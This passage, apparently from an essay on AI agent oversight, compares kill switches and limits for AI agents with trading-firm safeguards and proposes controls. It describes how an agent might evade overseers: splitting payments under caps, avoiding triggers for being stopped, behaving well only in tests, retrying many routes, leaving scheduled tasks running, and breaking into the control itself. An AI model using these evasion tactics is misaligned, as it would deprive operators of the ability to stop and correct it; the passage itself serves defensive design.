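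Whether an agent can be stopped safely depends on what it is doing. A research assistant can stop halfway through a report without harming anyone, but stopping an agent that has debited one account and not yet credited another leaves somebody short of money. As more services come to depend on agents, staff may hesitate to use the switch, and the consortium's worry about blocked payments will become more serious. A fallback arranged in advance would address both problems. Breeden asks whether banks should be able to take over one another's basic functions during a disruption, as under a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022. She had cyber attacks in mind, but a bank with such a backup could also switch off a faulty agent with much less fear.

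A company can control who restarts an agent by withdrawing its passwords and requiring a second person to reissue them, but it is harder to know whether restarting is safe. Knight's engineers could eventually find the code that kept sending orders, whereas a neural network's bad decision may not come from a single line of code that they could correct. Retraining might remove the behaviour or only make it rarer. The approver should ask for the agent to be tested many times in the same situation before letting it resume with lower limits, much as some trading firms begin with small pilot trades. The company also has to check for anything the agent left running elsewhere, such as a scheduled task, because the restart procedure wouldn't cover it.

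A payment agent with a spending cap meets nearly all of these conditions, so a bank could apply the trading safeguards to it with few changes. An agent with broad access to computers and the internet meets few of them unless its operator first restricts that access.

### An agent that can anticipate its overseers

The best argument against the analogy is that a capable AI agent, unlike a trading program, can take account of the rules and the people who enforce them. Knight's router would have sent the same orders whether or not somebody was watching. If a limit blocks a $10,000 payment, an agent might split it into smaller payments or wait until the limit resets. If being stopped would prevent the agent from finishing its task, it might avoid whatever causes people to stop it.

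Hall raised this problem when he asked how to tell compliance from not getting caught. The problem undermines testing in particular, because a model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave well only in the test. Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests and in real use.

Layered controls that work well against accidental faults could work poorly against an agent that keeps looking for a way round them. Three independent controls that each miss 10% of accidental faults together miss only 0.1%. But if an agent can try 1,000 different routes, and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An agent that learns from each failure should do better still.

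This is a good reason not to rely on limits designed for accidents. However, trading controls also had to constrain people, who understand their overseers very well. Citigroup's staff split an order to get under an exchange's limit, and an Infinium employee entered orders under a colleague's ID. Regulators and firms responded with controls that don't depend on the trader's cooperation, such as the broker's exclusive control of limits, independent risk staff and the drop copy.

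These controls carry over to AI agents better than a simple cap on order size does. Under them, an agent should have no access to its own limits, its activity records should come from the systems it acts on, and repeated attempts to pass a control should themselves trigger a stop. In the example above, stopping the agent after five failed attempts would cut its chance of success from 63% to about 0.5%.

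Fear of dismissal or prosecution restrains a trader but not an AI agent. A company can also run thousands of copies of an agent, so a limit of five attempts per copy might still allow thousands of attempts unless the company counts them together. Above all, an agent might break into the control itself, as OpenAI's agents broke into another company. The kill switch should therefore be on a separate system, with credentials that the agent has never held. A company can test this by giving a few skilled engineers the agent's permissions and asking them to keep a program running while somebody else tries to stop it.
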